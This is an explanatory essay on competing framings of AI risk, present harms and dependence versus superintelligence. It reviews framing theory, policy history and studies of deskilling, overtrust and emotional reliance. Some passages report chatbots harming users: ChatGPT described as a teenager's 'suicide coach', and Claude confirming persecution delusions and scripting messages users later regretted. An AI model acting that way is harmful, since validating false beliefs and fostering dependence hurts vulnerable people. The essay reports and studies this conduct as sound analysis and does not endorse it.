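# AI risk as a present human problem or a superintelligence problem: how the framing affects public debate

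## What the two ways of describing AI risk are, and how they came to compete

People who warn about artificial intelligence disagree over which danger the public should hear about first. Some point to present harms, the damage that AI systems already do to people: biased decisions, deception, job loss, and a growing dependence on AI for thinking, decisions or company. Others point to the possibility that people will lose control of superintelligence, AI that outperforms humans in essentially all intellectual tasks. They call this an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Both groups use the phrase "AI risk", often to mean quite different things.

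In September 2025, Matthew Raine spoke to a US Senate subcommittee about his son Adam, who had taken his own life that April at sixteen. Adam had talked for months with ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. In *Written Testimony*, Raine (2025) said that "what began as a homework helper" became a confidant and finally a "suicide coach". His one request was that OpenAI guarantee to families that ChatGPT is safe, or else take the model Adam had used off the market.

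A year later Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals. In a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The post drew more than 24 million views within days.

Raine and Coxon were not answering each other, and a reader could believe both accounts, since nothing in Raine's is evidence against Coxon's. The two accounts still compete because newspapers, voters and legislators have limited attention to give to AI.

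### Frames, agendas and salience

Communication researchers would say that Raine and Coxon framed AI differently. In *Framing*, Entman (1993) defined framing something as picking out certain sides of it to "make them more salient" in a text, and so promote a particular view of it. He divided that view into a definition of the problem, a diagnosis of its cause, a moral judgment and a remedy. In his example, American reporters during the cold war treated certain foreign civil wars as problems, traced them to communist rebels, condemned the rebels' aggression and commended US support for the other side.

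Raine's testimony fits this scheme closely. The problem is a teenager's isolation with a chatbot, and the cause is commercial haste. Raine cited reports that OpenAI had squeezed months of safety testing into one week to beat a Google product to market. He blamed the company for putting market share above young people's safety and named a remedy. For Coxon, the problem is everyone's death, and the cause is an industry that has not grasped the "civilizational stakes" of its rush toward superintelligence, as quoted in *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'* (Chivers, 2026).

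What a frame leaves out can matter as much as what it includes. To make this point, Entman drew on an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programs against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When told that the first program would "save" 200 people for certain, 72 percent chose it. When told that the same program would let 400 "die", 22 percent did. The experiment shows that wording alone can reverse a choice, but it is an imperfect guide to the AI dispute because Kahneman and Tversky described the same consequences in two ways, whereas Raine and Coxon described different consequences. Entman also warned that finding a frame in a text does not prove that readers adopted it, since they bring their own beliefs.

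Framing concerns how people describe an issue. Agenda-setting is the influence of news coverage on which issues, and which aspects of an issue, people think are important. The political scientist Bernard Cohen wrote in 1963 that the press often fails to change opinions but is "stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think about". McCombs and Shaw tested this idea during the 1968 US presidential campaign in *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media*. They interviewed 100 voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, who had not definitely decided how to vote, and asked what the government should concentrate on, regardless of what politicians were saying. They also coded campaign coverage in the nine newspapers, magazines and news broadcasts that supplied most of the town's political information. The voters' ranking of the main issues matched the emphasis in the major news items almost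 perfectly (a correlation of +.967).

It is easy to read too much into that figure, which compares voters as a group with the news as a whole over a short list of issues. Editors may follow the public's concerns as well as lead them, and McCombs and Shaw wrote that their correlations did not prove the effect. In *Agenda-Setting Research*, Weaver, McCombs and Shaw (2004) described the evidence as mixed but on the whole favorable, especially for issues that most people do not experience directly, such as foreign policy. If that holds for AI, news coverage should shape people's views of superintelligence, which nobody has experienced, more than their views of a chatbot their child uses every evening.

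Coverage is supposed to change an issue's salience, meaning how high it ranks among the problems people think matter. Entman used the word more narrowly, for how noticeable or memorable a single piece of information is. Raine described low salience when he said that the dangers of ChatGPT, which his family took for a study tool, "were not on our radar".

Weaver and colleagues distinguish two levels of agenda-setting. At the first level, coverage affects whether people consider something an issue and how high they rank it, such as whether they think AI is worth worrying about compared with prices or crime. At the second level, coverage affects which aspect of the issue people have in mind, such as whether they think of a lonely teenager or of extinction when they worry about AI. Journalists can fit only a few aspects of any subject into the news, so the aspects compete for space.

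The two ways of describing AI risk can compete for a share of AI coverage and still both gain when that coverage grows. Suppose a newspaper runs 100 stories on AI risk in one year, 70 about present harms and 30 about superintelligence, and 200 the next year, split evenly. The share about present harms has dropped from 70 to 50 percent, and a campaigner against biased hiring software might feel pushed aside. But the number of stories about present harms has risen from 70 to 100, and total coverage of AI risk has doubled. Whether the campaigner has lost anything depends on what is scarce. The campaigner may have lost nothing if the goal is to raise readers' concern, which can grow, but the share may be what counts if the goal is to win a legislative committee's time for a single AI bill. The same ambiguity recurs in arguments about the distraction hypothesis, the claim that attention to existential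 risk reduces attention to present harms.

The aspect of an issue that the media emphasize can also change how important people think the whole issue is. Between 1992 and 1994, the proportion of Texans who named crime as the country's most important problem rose from 2 percent to more than a third, while crime rates were falling. Weaver and colleagues report that concern tracked the amount of crime coverage (a correlation of +.70) and tracked the number of stories presenting crime as a threat to the average person somewhat more closely (+.78). The difference between those correlations is small, and a German case is clearer evidence. In 1990 the tabloid *Bild* ran more and more stories about the former East Germany's troubles, nearly all of them optimistic, and its readers came to rank those troubles as less important.

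### Two distinctions inside one opposition

Commentators tend to contrast "immediate", human-centered risks with "distant" risks from superintelligence, as if the source of a danger always determined when it would occur. Some research makes the same assumption. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) sorted 74 Swedish opinion articles by the risks they discussed. Articles about a concrete, current problem counted as short-term, and those about hypothetical scenarios or existential threats to humanity counted as long-term. The researchers reasonably chose this rule because opinion writers seldom give dates. But it would classify Coxon's warning as long-term, although Coxon put the catastrophe within about four years.

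The debate involves two separate questions. One is when the danger arrives, and the other is whether it comes from what people do, and stop doing, as they come to rely on AI, or from machines that surpass people and escape their control.

There are examples of every combination of source and timing. Keesing and Sunderland (2025), who work on technology policy at the advocacy group Issue One, cite figures from the nonprofit Common Sense Media showing that 72 percent of American teenagers have tried an AI companion and roughly one in three rely on them for social interaction or relationships. This danger comes from people's reliance on AI and is already here. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) describes a danger that comes from the machines themselves and could come soon. It reports that the safety researcher Paul Christiano sees "meaningful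 risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* made the subject widely known, also wrote about danger from machines but declined to give a date. In a preface quoted in Undark's *When Artificial Intelligence Gets Too Clever by Half* (2017), he denied that the argument required the world to be "on the threshold of a big breakthrough". The remaining combination is slow dependence, which researchers call gradual disempowerment. Institutions might come to rely on AI instead of people, one function at a time over decades, until people have little influence left.

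| | Already here, or expected within years | Building or expected over decades |
|---|---|---|
| **Danger from people's reliance on AI** | Teenagers who depend on AI companions for friendship | Gradual disempowerment, as institutions rely on AI instead of people |
| **Danger from machines that surpass people** | Christiano's warning of lost control in the very near term | Bostrom's superintelligence, arriving at an unknown date |

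Most of the public argument has been between the positions in the top left and bottom right of this table. People who hold either of the other two positions can't use "immediate" to mean "human" or "distant" to mean "superintelligent".

The table doesn't show whether anyone has observed the harm, a difference that matters a great deal to critics of the superintelligence frame. Raine could bring senators a record of his son's conversations, whereas warnings of human extinction rely on forecasts, whether the predicted date is 2029 or 2080. An earlier date makes a warning more urgent if the forecast is right, but does not by itself make the warning better supported.

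### From Bostrom's book to the warnings of 2026

Bostrom argued that people should prepare early for an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself at increasing speed, because it is possible and its consequences would be enormous. Others soon objected to giving this risk priority. In 2016 Kate Crawford, then a researcher at Microsoft, wrote in the *New York Times* that superintelligence was at worst "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". Baum (2016) quoted the line in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and replied that short-term and long-term problems were not so distinct and that the AI community could work on both at once.

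That October Crawford made the complaint in *Nature* with the law professor Ryan Calo. They saw a "blind spot" in AI research. Hospitals and courts were already using automated systems, but there was no agreed method for assessing the lasting effects on the people subject to them. One of their examples was a program that predicted which pneumonia patients would develop complications. It advised doctors to send patients with asthma home, although asthma made them high-risk. The hospital had always sent such patients straight to intensive care, so they seldom appeared in the records of people who had needed further care, and the program wrongly treated them as low-risk. The error involved neither superintelligence nor a malfunction in the usual sense. Crawford and Calo called thought experiments about powerful AI valuable and did not want them to stop, but objected that such scenarios dominated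 public debate.

By 2020, specialists took the division between the two frames for granted, well before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and gave the argument a mass audience. In summer 2020, Chubb, Reed and Cowling interviewed 25 scholars for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022). The scholars described the usual negative stories about AI as either "existentially spectacular" or "individually threatening". The interviews record what these scholars believed about AI stories, and the researchers did not count the stories themselves.

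In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter that eventually gathered more than 31,000 signatures. It called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter used both frames. It asked whether people should let machines spread propaganda and automate away all the jobs, and then whether they should build nonhuman minds that might replace them and risk losing control of civilization.

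The first work in the letter's reference list was a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, known as "Stochastic Parrots". On March 31, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) responded to the letter in their *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, saying that the harms of AI were "real and present" and came from the actions of people and corporations. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, including watermarks for synthetic media, but found them "overshadowed by fearmongering and AI hype". They also argued that talk of powerful digital minds shifts responsibility from the companies that build the systems to the systems themselves.

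Gebru and colleagues went too far when they added that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms. The signatories had raised propaganda and jobs, and had asked for liability rules as well as the watermarks. The complaint about proportion is harder to dismiss, because a pause on models stronger than GPT-4 would not have changed any system already in use.

Two months later, on May 30, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced a statement that reduced the superintelligence frame to one sentence. It said that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

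In Entman's terms, the sentence supplies a problem and the outline of a remedy, but no cause and nobody to blame. That may help explain why the heads of three competing companies all signed it, since a sentence about reckless competition between companies would have been harder for them to endorse. The sentence also leaves out present harms, although in the press release the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, spoke of grappling with misuse and misinformation at the same time as extinction. He also remarked that pandemics "were not on the public's radar before COVID-19", an image Raine would use two years later for a different danger. People who read only the sentence saw only the extinction frame, and within a month a *Nature* editorial was urging people to stop talking about an AI doomsday and attend to today's risks.

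Governments took up the argument in November 2023, when Britain held the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Before the summit, more than 100 organizations sent Prime Minister Rishi Sunak a letter that the TUC, Britain's trade union federation, helped to coordinate. They called the summit "overly focused on speculation" about remote existential risks and wanted it to deal with workers fired by algorithms and borrowers profiled by lenders based on their postcode.

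US Vice President Kamala Harris went further and contested what the words mean. In *Remarks by the Vice President on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Harris (2023) described an old man who loses his health plan because of a faulty algorithm and asked, "is that not existential for him?" Entman had observed that once a term is widely accepted, speakers who avoid it risk losing credibility. Harris kept the terms "existential" and "AI safety" but tried to broaden their meaning.

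At the summit, 28 countries and the European Union addressed both kinds of risk in one text, the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They called bias, privacy and fairness "critically important", and warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. The governments mostly welcomed work going on elsewhere on everyday harms, but they set out their own agenda for the most capable models and promised to support an international research network.

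The stories about chatbots and teenage suicide changed what "present harms" brought to mind. Crawford and Calo, the civil society groups and Harris had mostly described people affected by algorithms that someone else had chosen to use, such as defendants, borrowers and patients. Adam Raine chose to use ChatGPT himself, repeatedly, and the harm his father described grew out of his attachment to it. Adam's father and two other parents spoke at the first major hearing that US lawmakers held on chatbot safety, according to Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*. He reminded the senators that Altman had publicly described releasing AI systems to the world and learning from feedback "while the stakes are relatively low". "Low stakes for who?" he asked. The stakes of a chatbot may look low next to extinction, which Altman had signed a statement about, but Adam's father was judging them by the death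 of his son.

Campaigners have moved between the two descriptions. In the autumn of 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it. In March 2026 it published a "Pro-Human AI Declaration" about companies replacing people in more and more roles, and about dignity, liberty and community.

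In September 2026, warnings came from inside the industry. Hinton, Bengio and scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic, along with Coxon and Christiano, told governments that automating AI research could set off an intelligence explosion, as Stan (2026) reported in *The window for action may close*. It was fair to call the danger "distant" when Bostrom declined to say when it would arrive. Using the word now takes a side in the dispute, and a critic who does so has to show why people who build these systems are wrong about the next few years.

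Four positions have come out of this history. Some hold that dependence on AI is the main danger, because it is already changing how people think and whom they confide in. Some hold that talk of superintelligence distracts from present harms, though a person could fear dependence most and still doubt that anyone is being distracted. Others would keep superintelligence at the center of the debate because a loss of control might be impossible to undo. And some reject the choice, arguing that dependence is itself a way of losing control, even if AI never turns against people.

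## The case that dependence on AI is the main danger, and its evidence

People who see dependence as the main danger think AI can cause harm without becoming much more capable than it is now. In their view, the harm comes from people handing over their judgment, which they can do as easily with a mediocre machine as with a brilliant one.

The fear of depending on machines predates computers. In E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" (1909), people live alone in underground rooms while a worldwide Machine supplies their food, music and conversation. The Machine eventually breaks down, rather than turning against them, and by then nobody understands it well enough to repair it. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, saw a milder form of dependence in the 1960s after writing Eliza, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements into questions. He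 was alarmed that people confided in Eliza even when they knew it was a program. In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he argued that people should keep certain decisions for themselves even if computers became able to make them.

### What people hand over

The philosopher Daniel Dennett applied this worry to modern AI in a 2015 essay for Edge, an online forum for scientists and philosophers. He thought the story of superintelligent machines taking over had "the earmarks of an urban legend". The real danger, he wrote, was "basically clueless machines being ceded authority far beyond their competence".

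Dennett argues that authority can pass to machines without anyone deciding that it should, because each step is sensible. It makes sense to use a calculator for large calculations, and satellite navigation tracks a driver's position better than the driver can. Medical diagnosis could follow the same pattern. If software diagnoses an illness more reliably than any doctor, a doctor who overrules it risks a malpractice suit. Most doctors will then defer to the software, even when they have good reason to doubt it.

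Dennett did not object to delegating the drudgery of thought to machines, provided that people did not fool themselves about what the machines understood and kept up their own skills. The argument is strongest when these two conditions depend on each other. A doctor who stops diagnosing unaided may get worse both at diagnosis and at noticing when the software is wrong. People whose judgment has weakened may not notice the loss, whereas someone denied a loan by a biased algorithm at least knows that they didn't get it.

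Dennett's word "clueless" fits current AI less well than the systems he had in mind, such as IBM's Watson. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a randomized trial in which GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent on diagnostic cases, while physicians without it scored 74 percent. As machines improve, the objection that they are incompetent weakens, but people have better reasons to defer to them, so the concern about losing unused skills grows.

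Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, is concerned with how people describe themselves. At a conference in September 2023, she asked Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the extinction statement, how a system without empathy or moral intelligence could count as "superhuman" merely because it solved problems faster. Bengio asked whether she didn't think her brain was a machine. In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, Vallor presents the exchange as a disagreement more about human beings than about AI. OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". That definition leaves out playing with a child and anything else that has no market price. People who accept it may come to see themselves as slow, inefficient machines, and then they will see little loss in being replaced.

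Bengio could accept nearly all of this and still warn that people may lose control of AI, since a system does not need feelings to outmaneuver them. Vallor agrees that unpredictable systems are dangerous in critical infrastructure and defense, so her argument counts more against the superintelligence frame's vocabulary than against its predictions. Her argument also depends on the empirical claim that talk of "superhuman" AI changes how people think of themselves, for which she offers only anecdotal support. She writes that when a speaker tells an audience that ChatGPT only generates expected patterns of language, someone is likely to answer in all seriousness, "But so are we."

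Nir Eisikovits, a philosopher at the University of Massachusetts Boston, responded to the extinction statement within months of its release. His Scientific American article, *AI Is an Existential Threat—Just Not the Way You Think*, argued that the risk is "existential in the philosophical rather than apocalyptic sense". People make judgments all day about whom to hire, who should get a loan and what to watch, and they are likely to get worse at making them if they do it less often. Recommendation software also leaves less room for chance discoveries, and chatbots threaten the writing assignments through which students learn to think critically. Eisikovits wrote that humanity would survive all this, but its way of existing would be poorer. Kamala Harris also broadened the word "existential" later that year, to cover a man who loses his health plan, but Eisikovits's use was broader still because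 it included people who might never notice that they had lost anything.

Dennett and Eisikovits could call dependence the *main* danger only if they also thought AI was very unlikely to cause extinction, since a larger chance of extinction would outweigh a slow impoverishment that everyone survives. Dennett compared the takeover story to a legend. Eisikovits called such scenarios science fiction, partly because he thought AI applications carried out specific tasks and could not plan toward broader goals. That argument is weaker now that companies have built AI agents that plan and complete long tasks on their own. The evidence below can help show whether dependence is a danger and how large it is, but not whether it is worse than other dangers.

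Researchers study at least four kinds of dependence, mostly in separate fields. People can lose skills, trust AI's judgment too much, rely on AI emotionally, or work in institutions that cannot run without it. Evidence for one kind is weak evidence for the others. For example, a teenager who confides only in a chatbot may still be able to do math without one.

### Loss of skill

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three of the strongest experiments, with 1,222 American adults recruited online. The researchers randomly gave some participants an assistant based on GPT-5 while they solved a series of problems. They had loaded it with the solutions, so a participant could get one by typing "answer?". Then they took the assistant away without warning and gave everyone three more problems. There was no penalty for wrong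 answers or skipping, so the researchers treated skipping as a sign that someone had stopped trying.

| Experiment | People analyzed | Solved without AI: AI group | Solved without AI: control group | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, with a test beforehand | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

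The 17-point gap in the first experiment is probably too large. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but members of the AI group could reach three by copying from the AI. Mostly because of this rule, the control group's results lost 43 of 163 people and the AI group's only 6 of 191, which left more weak solvers in the AI group. Liu and colleagues recognized the problem and repeated the experiment with a test before anyone had AI. The gap shrank to six points, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. Six points is the better estimate for fractions, and still a noticeable effect for a session of about 15 minutes.

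How people used the assistant seems to matter. In the second experiment, the 61 percent who said they had mainly used it to get answers later solved 65 percent of the problems on their own. Those who had asked for hints solved 76 percent, about the same as the control group, and the few who ignored the assistant did best, at 89 percent. But participants chose how to use it, and more motivated people may simply have asked for fewer answers. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes an experiment with logic puzzles that has the same problem. People who requested AI help did worse after losing it, but they had decided for themselves whether to request it.

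The people in these experiments probably did not lose a skill, since adults do not forget fractions in a quarter of an hour. The control group had just practiced on 11 or 12 problems that many in the AI group had not really attempted, and some in that group may have been annoyed to lose the AI's help. Liu and colleagues tested people within minutes, so they could not tell whether the effect would last until the next day.

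Other studies have looked at longer periods. *When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026) summarizes a randomized study by André Barcaui, in which undergraduates took a test 45 days after studying. Those who had unrestricted access to ChatGPT scored lower than those who had used traditional methods. *PAUSE* (2026) summarizes a much larger analysis, of 3.2 million interactions with tutoring software over ten years. After OpenAI released ChatGPT, students spent far less time on the kinds of problem that AI could answer, and they later remembered less in supervised tests. This analysis was not a randomized study, so other changes in those years may have contributed. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if the laboratory results carried over to ordinary study.

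AI may also make it harder for working adults to learn new skills. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 experienced programmers to complete two tasks with a software library that none had used before. Half had an assistant based on GPT-4o. Those with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower than the others on a 27-point quiz taken afterward without AI. They also didn't finish the tasks significantly faster, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions for the assistant.

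The researchers watched recordings of the sessions to see where the difference came from. The typical programmer ran into three errors without AI and one with it, and the two groups' quiz scores differed most on finding faults in code. Seven people who asked the assistant only conceptual questions and fixed their own errors averaged 65 percent on the quiz, while four who let it write everything averaged 39 percent. These percentages are rough because the groups were so small, and an hour with an unfamiliar library is weak evidence about the effects of years on the job. The study was done at Anthropic, which sells coding assistants and so had no obvious commercial reason to want this result.

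Shen and Tamkin also had trouble keeping participants from using AI. In an early pilot, 35 percent of those who were supposed to work without it used it anyway. After stricter warnings, about a quarter still did. The researchers had to switch to a different pool of workers and check the screen recordings to get a usable control group. They treat this as a practical nuisance, but it may be as good a sign of dependence as the quiz scores.

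Over several years, AI's effect on people's skills may depend largely on whether they use it in place of practice or in addition to it. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) followed 10,419 users of a competitive programming website from 2018 to 2025. The site does not enforce any restriction on AI, but the major international contests prohibit it and supervise entrants in person. The results suggest that the people who qualified for those contests had added AI to their practice, while those who used it to avoid practice tended to fall short. Two programmers could produce equally good work with AI but differ widely in what they could do without it.

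These people were all still learning, but Dennett's "use it or lose it" is about people who already have a skill. The best evidence on them comes from colonoscopy, where software can highlight possible growths on the screen as the doctor moves the camera. A 2025 study of Polish clinics compared colonoscopies done without AI before the clinics introduced it with those done without it afterward. The share in which doctors found a potentially precancerous growth fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent, HMP Global Learning Network reported. The researchers concluded that continuous exposure to AI "might" reduce detection. They had not randomly assigned anyone to AI, and something else may have changed between the two periods.

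A Norwegian trial has since failed to find the same effect. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures, first without detection software, then with it, then without it again. Among less experienced doctors, the share of procedures that found a growth of at least five millimeters rose from 31.9 to 39.5 percent with the software. The share fell to 36.3 percent after the researchers removed the software, which was almost exactly the starting level after adjusting for differences between patients. Experienced doctors' results hardly changed throughout. Neither group showed a lasting improvement or a loss of skill from using the software.

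Neither study is conclusive, because they counted different growths and both compared earlier procedures with later ones. The Norwegian trial also included only thirteen doctors, and three of the less experienced ones did 25 or fewer procedures in the final phase. Its results are still hard to reconcile with a decline as large as the Polish estimate, but they are compatible with a smaller one. Sánchez's review appeared four months after the Norwegian trial and reported only the Polish decline.

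The case that AI interrupts learning is therefore stronger than the case that it makes experts lose their skills, but *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that current evidence does not prove that AI is eroding learning at scale. Researchers can measure learning in experiments with a few hundred people. AI companies can observe millions of people working, but their records show what users produced, not what they learned.

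### Overtrust in AI's judgment

A person can keep every skill and still defer to a machine that is wrong. In medical experiments that Sánchez reviewed, people reading mammograms became much less accurate when the AI's suggestions were incorrect. Faulty advice from a language model misled even physicians who had been trained in AI literacy, which is a reason to doubt that training will solve the problem. Sánchez rated this evidence as weak because the experiments were small or simulated, or lacked a comparison group that would isolate the cause.

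In the trial where GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent, physicians who had access to it scored 76 percent, which was not significantly better than the 74 percent scored by physicians without it. The physicians with access would have done much better if they had copied the model's answers. People have trouble knowing when a machine is more reliable than they are, so they can trust it too little as well as too much. Dennett's argument assumes that excessive trust becomes more common as people get used to the machines, and none of these studies lasted long enough to show that.

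Surveys suggest that office workers apply less scrutiny when they use AI. In one survey by researchers at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, which Shen and Tamkin cite, knowledge workers reported making less mental effort when they used generative AI. However, the respondents were judging their own thinking, and they may have chosen to use AI for tasks that needed little thought.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of deference outside work, analyzed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, during one week of December 2025. About 60 percent of them involved Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers looked for "situational disempowerment", which they say occurs when a conversation leads people to form false beliefs about reality, make value judgments that are not really their own, or act against their values. Since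 transcripts seldom reveal what a person values, the researchers mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. Claude Opus 4.5 rated each relevant conversation from none to severe.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential to distort someone's view of reality, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In some of these, the chatbot confirmed elaborate beliefs about surveillance and persecution over 30 or more exchanges, using words such as "CONFIRMED". Other users asked for complete scripts for romantic messages, including emojis and how many hours to wait, and appeared to send them as written. A few came back to say "it wasn't me" about the message they had sent and to express regret.

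Severe cases are rare, but the researchers estimated that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would still produce about 76,000 with severe potential to distort users' view of reality. Moderate or severe potential of any type appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in fewer than 1 percent of those about software. Users gave conversations with moderate or severe potential a thumbs-up more often than average. If that holds generally, a company that trains its chatbot to earn users' approval could make the problem worse without intending to.

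Anthropic's model graded conversations with Anthropic's own product, and the checks on its ratings were lenient. The ratings were within one level of a human rater's more than 95 percent of the time, but the scale had only four levels. The researchers also saw only single conversations, so they could not follow what happened to people afterward. Their figures could be too low, because people who act on bad advice may never return to report it.

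### Emotional reliance

Sharma and colleagues also rated signs of attachment and reliance in the same conversations. A user with severe attachment might write "I don't know who I am without you", and one with severe reliance might be unable to get through a day without the chatbot. Severe attachment and severe reliance each appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, was more common, at about one in 300.

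The more attached or reliant a user was, the more often the conversation showed potential for disempowerment and signs that it had occurred, though the researchers did not count attachment as harmful in itself. Emotional reliance matters to the wider argument because people may find it harder to question advice from something they love. But disempowerment could also lead to attachment, or distress could lead people both to cling to a chatbot and to believe it.

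The worst dependence probably occurs on products other than Claude. About 40 percent of the conversations were about software development, and people who want a companion can use apps designed for that. Adam Raine's father told the Senate that his son started using ChatGPT for homework and came to confide in it. In 2025 researchers from MIT and OpenAI asked nearly 1,000 people to use ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, daily for four weeks, and randomly assigned them to text or voice and to different types of conversation. Those who used it most reported more loneliness and more dependence at the end. But the researchers had not assigned how much people used it, so loneliness may have caused the heavier use.

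The evidence and the public story differ most on emotional reliance. Raine's testimony is detailed and terrible, but it concerns one boy. The large studies find weak associations among people who are mostly fine. Both can be accurate if chatbots seriously harm a few users and have little effect on the rest, because studies of averages are badly suited to finding such rare cases.

### Institutions that cannot run without AI

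Like Forster, whose Machine was a public utility, Dennett feared dependence on a whole system. He thought panic could destroy society within days if the internet crashed. Research on this kind of dependence is mostly theory, with some small studies of software teams.

Software engineers have long used the term "technical debt" for the extra work that hurriedly written code creates later. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) explains how researchers have adapted the idea. Margaret-Anne Storey, who studies software teams, uses "cognitive debt" for the loss of a team's shared understanding of its system. If AI writes most of a program and each programmer checks only a part, the program may work well for years with nobody able to explain why. Other researchers have looked for this loss of understanding in a focus group of 22 people and in 621 student diaries that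 describe accepting code without understanding it.

*Cognitive Debt* (2026) turns a similar idea into a mathematical model. Each person has a stock of ability that works without AI and a stock of debt, which is AI-assisted work they could not reproduce, check or correct alone. In every period, they choose what fraction of the difficult steps to pass to AI and how much effort to put into unaided practice, which reduces the debt. Using AI only as a tutor or to check work counts as passing on none of these steps, so the model distinguishes reliance from use. A model like this can show how a society might become fragile when many people accumulate such debt, but not that any society has.

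Sánchez describes hospital software for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that was already in clinical use when outside researchers tested it. It scored 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, and staff had not detected the weakness in routine use. The case hints at how an institution might fail to notice problems with AI it relies on. It shows institutional overtrust, but not yet an inability to cope without the software, because the hospital could have switched it off.

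Shen and Tamkin's experiment with programmers suggests how overtrust could turn into something harder to reverse. Companies expect people to supervise the code that AI writes, but the participants who learned with AI were weakest at finding faults. A firm that trained a whole generation of programmers this way would have supervisors who could not do the job. The idea of gradual disempowerment builds on this possibility, which quizzes alone could not confirm. Pedersen and colleagues tested 13 doctors by taking away their software. A comparable test of an institution would mean switching off AI across a hospital or company and seeing what stopped.

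### How a study of 54 people became a story about fried brains

One study of dependence drew worldwide attention, though it is weaker than several of those above. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) divided 54 people into three groups at the MIT Media Lab. One group wrote short essays with ChatGPT, one with a search engine and one with no tools. Each person wrote in three sessions while scalp electrodes recorded their brain activity (EEG). According to a summary with the same title, the participants were 18 to 39 years old and came from five Boston-area universities, and the ChatGPT group used GPT-4o.

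The ChatGPT group showed the weakest "connectivity", a measure of how closely activity at one electrode is linked with activity at another. They also felt the least ownership of their essays and struggled to quote from them. In a fourth session, 18 people switched from using ChatGPT to writing unaided, or the reverse. The former ChatGPT users still showed reduced connectivity in some frequency bands. The researchers proposed that these users had built up "cognitive debt", here meaning harm to the individual's own mind.

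The 206-page MIT paper appeared in June 2025, before peer review. In TIME, Andrew Chow wrote that it suggested AI "could actually harm learning", and noted its small sample. Other outlets were less restrained. BGNES's *Is ChatGPT Making Us Dumber* quotes the headlines "How ChatGPT Fries Our Brains" and "Is ChatGPT Destroying the Human Mind?", and The Decoder titled its article *ChatGPT might be draining your brain, MIT warns*.

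In *FAQ for "Your Brain on ChatGPT"*, the researchers Kosmyna and Hauptmann (2025) asked reporters not to use the words "stupid", "dumb", "brain rot", "harm" or "damage", and later added "brain scans" and "terrifying findings". They also complained that many people, including journalists, had used language models to summarize the paper. The request had limited success. Axios' *AI's great brain-rot experiment* (2025) reported it but still used "brain-rot" in the headline.

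Reporters deserve only part of the blame. The researchers titled their paper *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, which recalls a famous American anti-drug advertisement. Their abstract said that ChatGPT users "consistently underperformed at neural, linguistic, and behavioral levels", which a journalist could fairly read as a description of harm. MIT also seems to have enjoyed the attention, judging by the MIT Media Lab's *Media Lab Brain Study on ChatGPT Sparks Global Media Coverage*.

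The electrodes recorded brain activity during a task. Lower activity doesn't show damage, just as using your leg muscles less by taking the elevator doesn't mean your leg is injured. Only the fourth session could reveal an effect that outlasted the use of ChatGPT, and it had 18 participants. In *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) calculated that a study of this design would need about 159. They also found that the researchers had run up to 1,000 statistical tests on the EEG data without making clear how they had corrected for the number of tests, which makes false positives likely. In one frequency band, the ChatGPT group had more significant connections than the group without tools.

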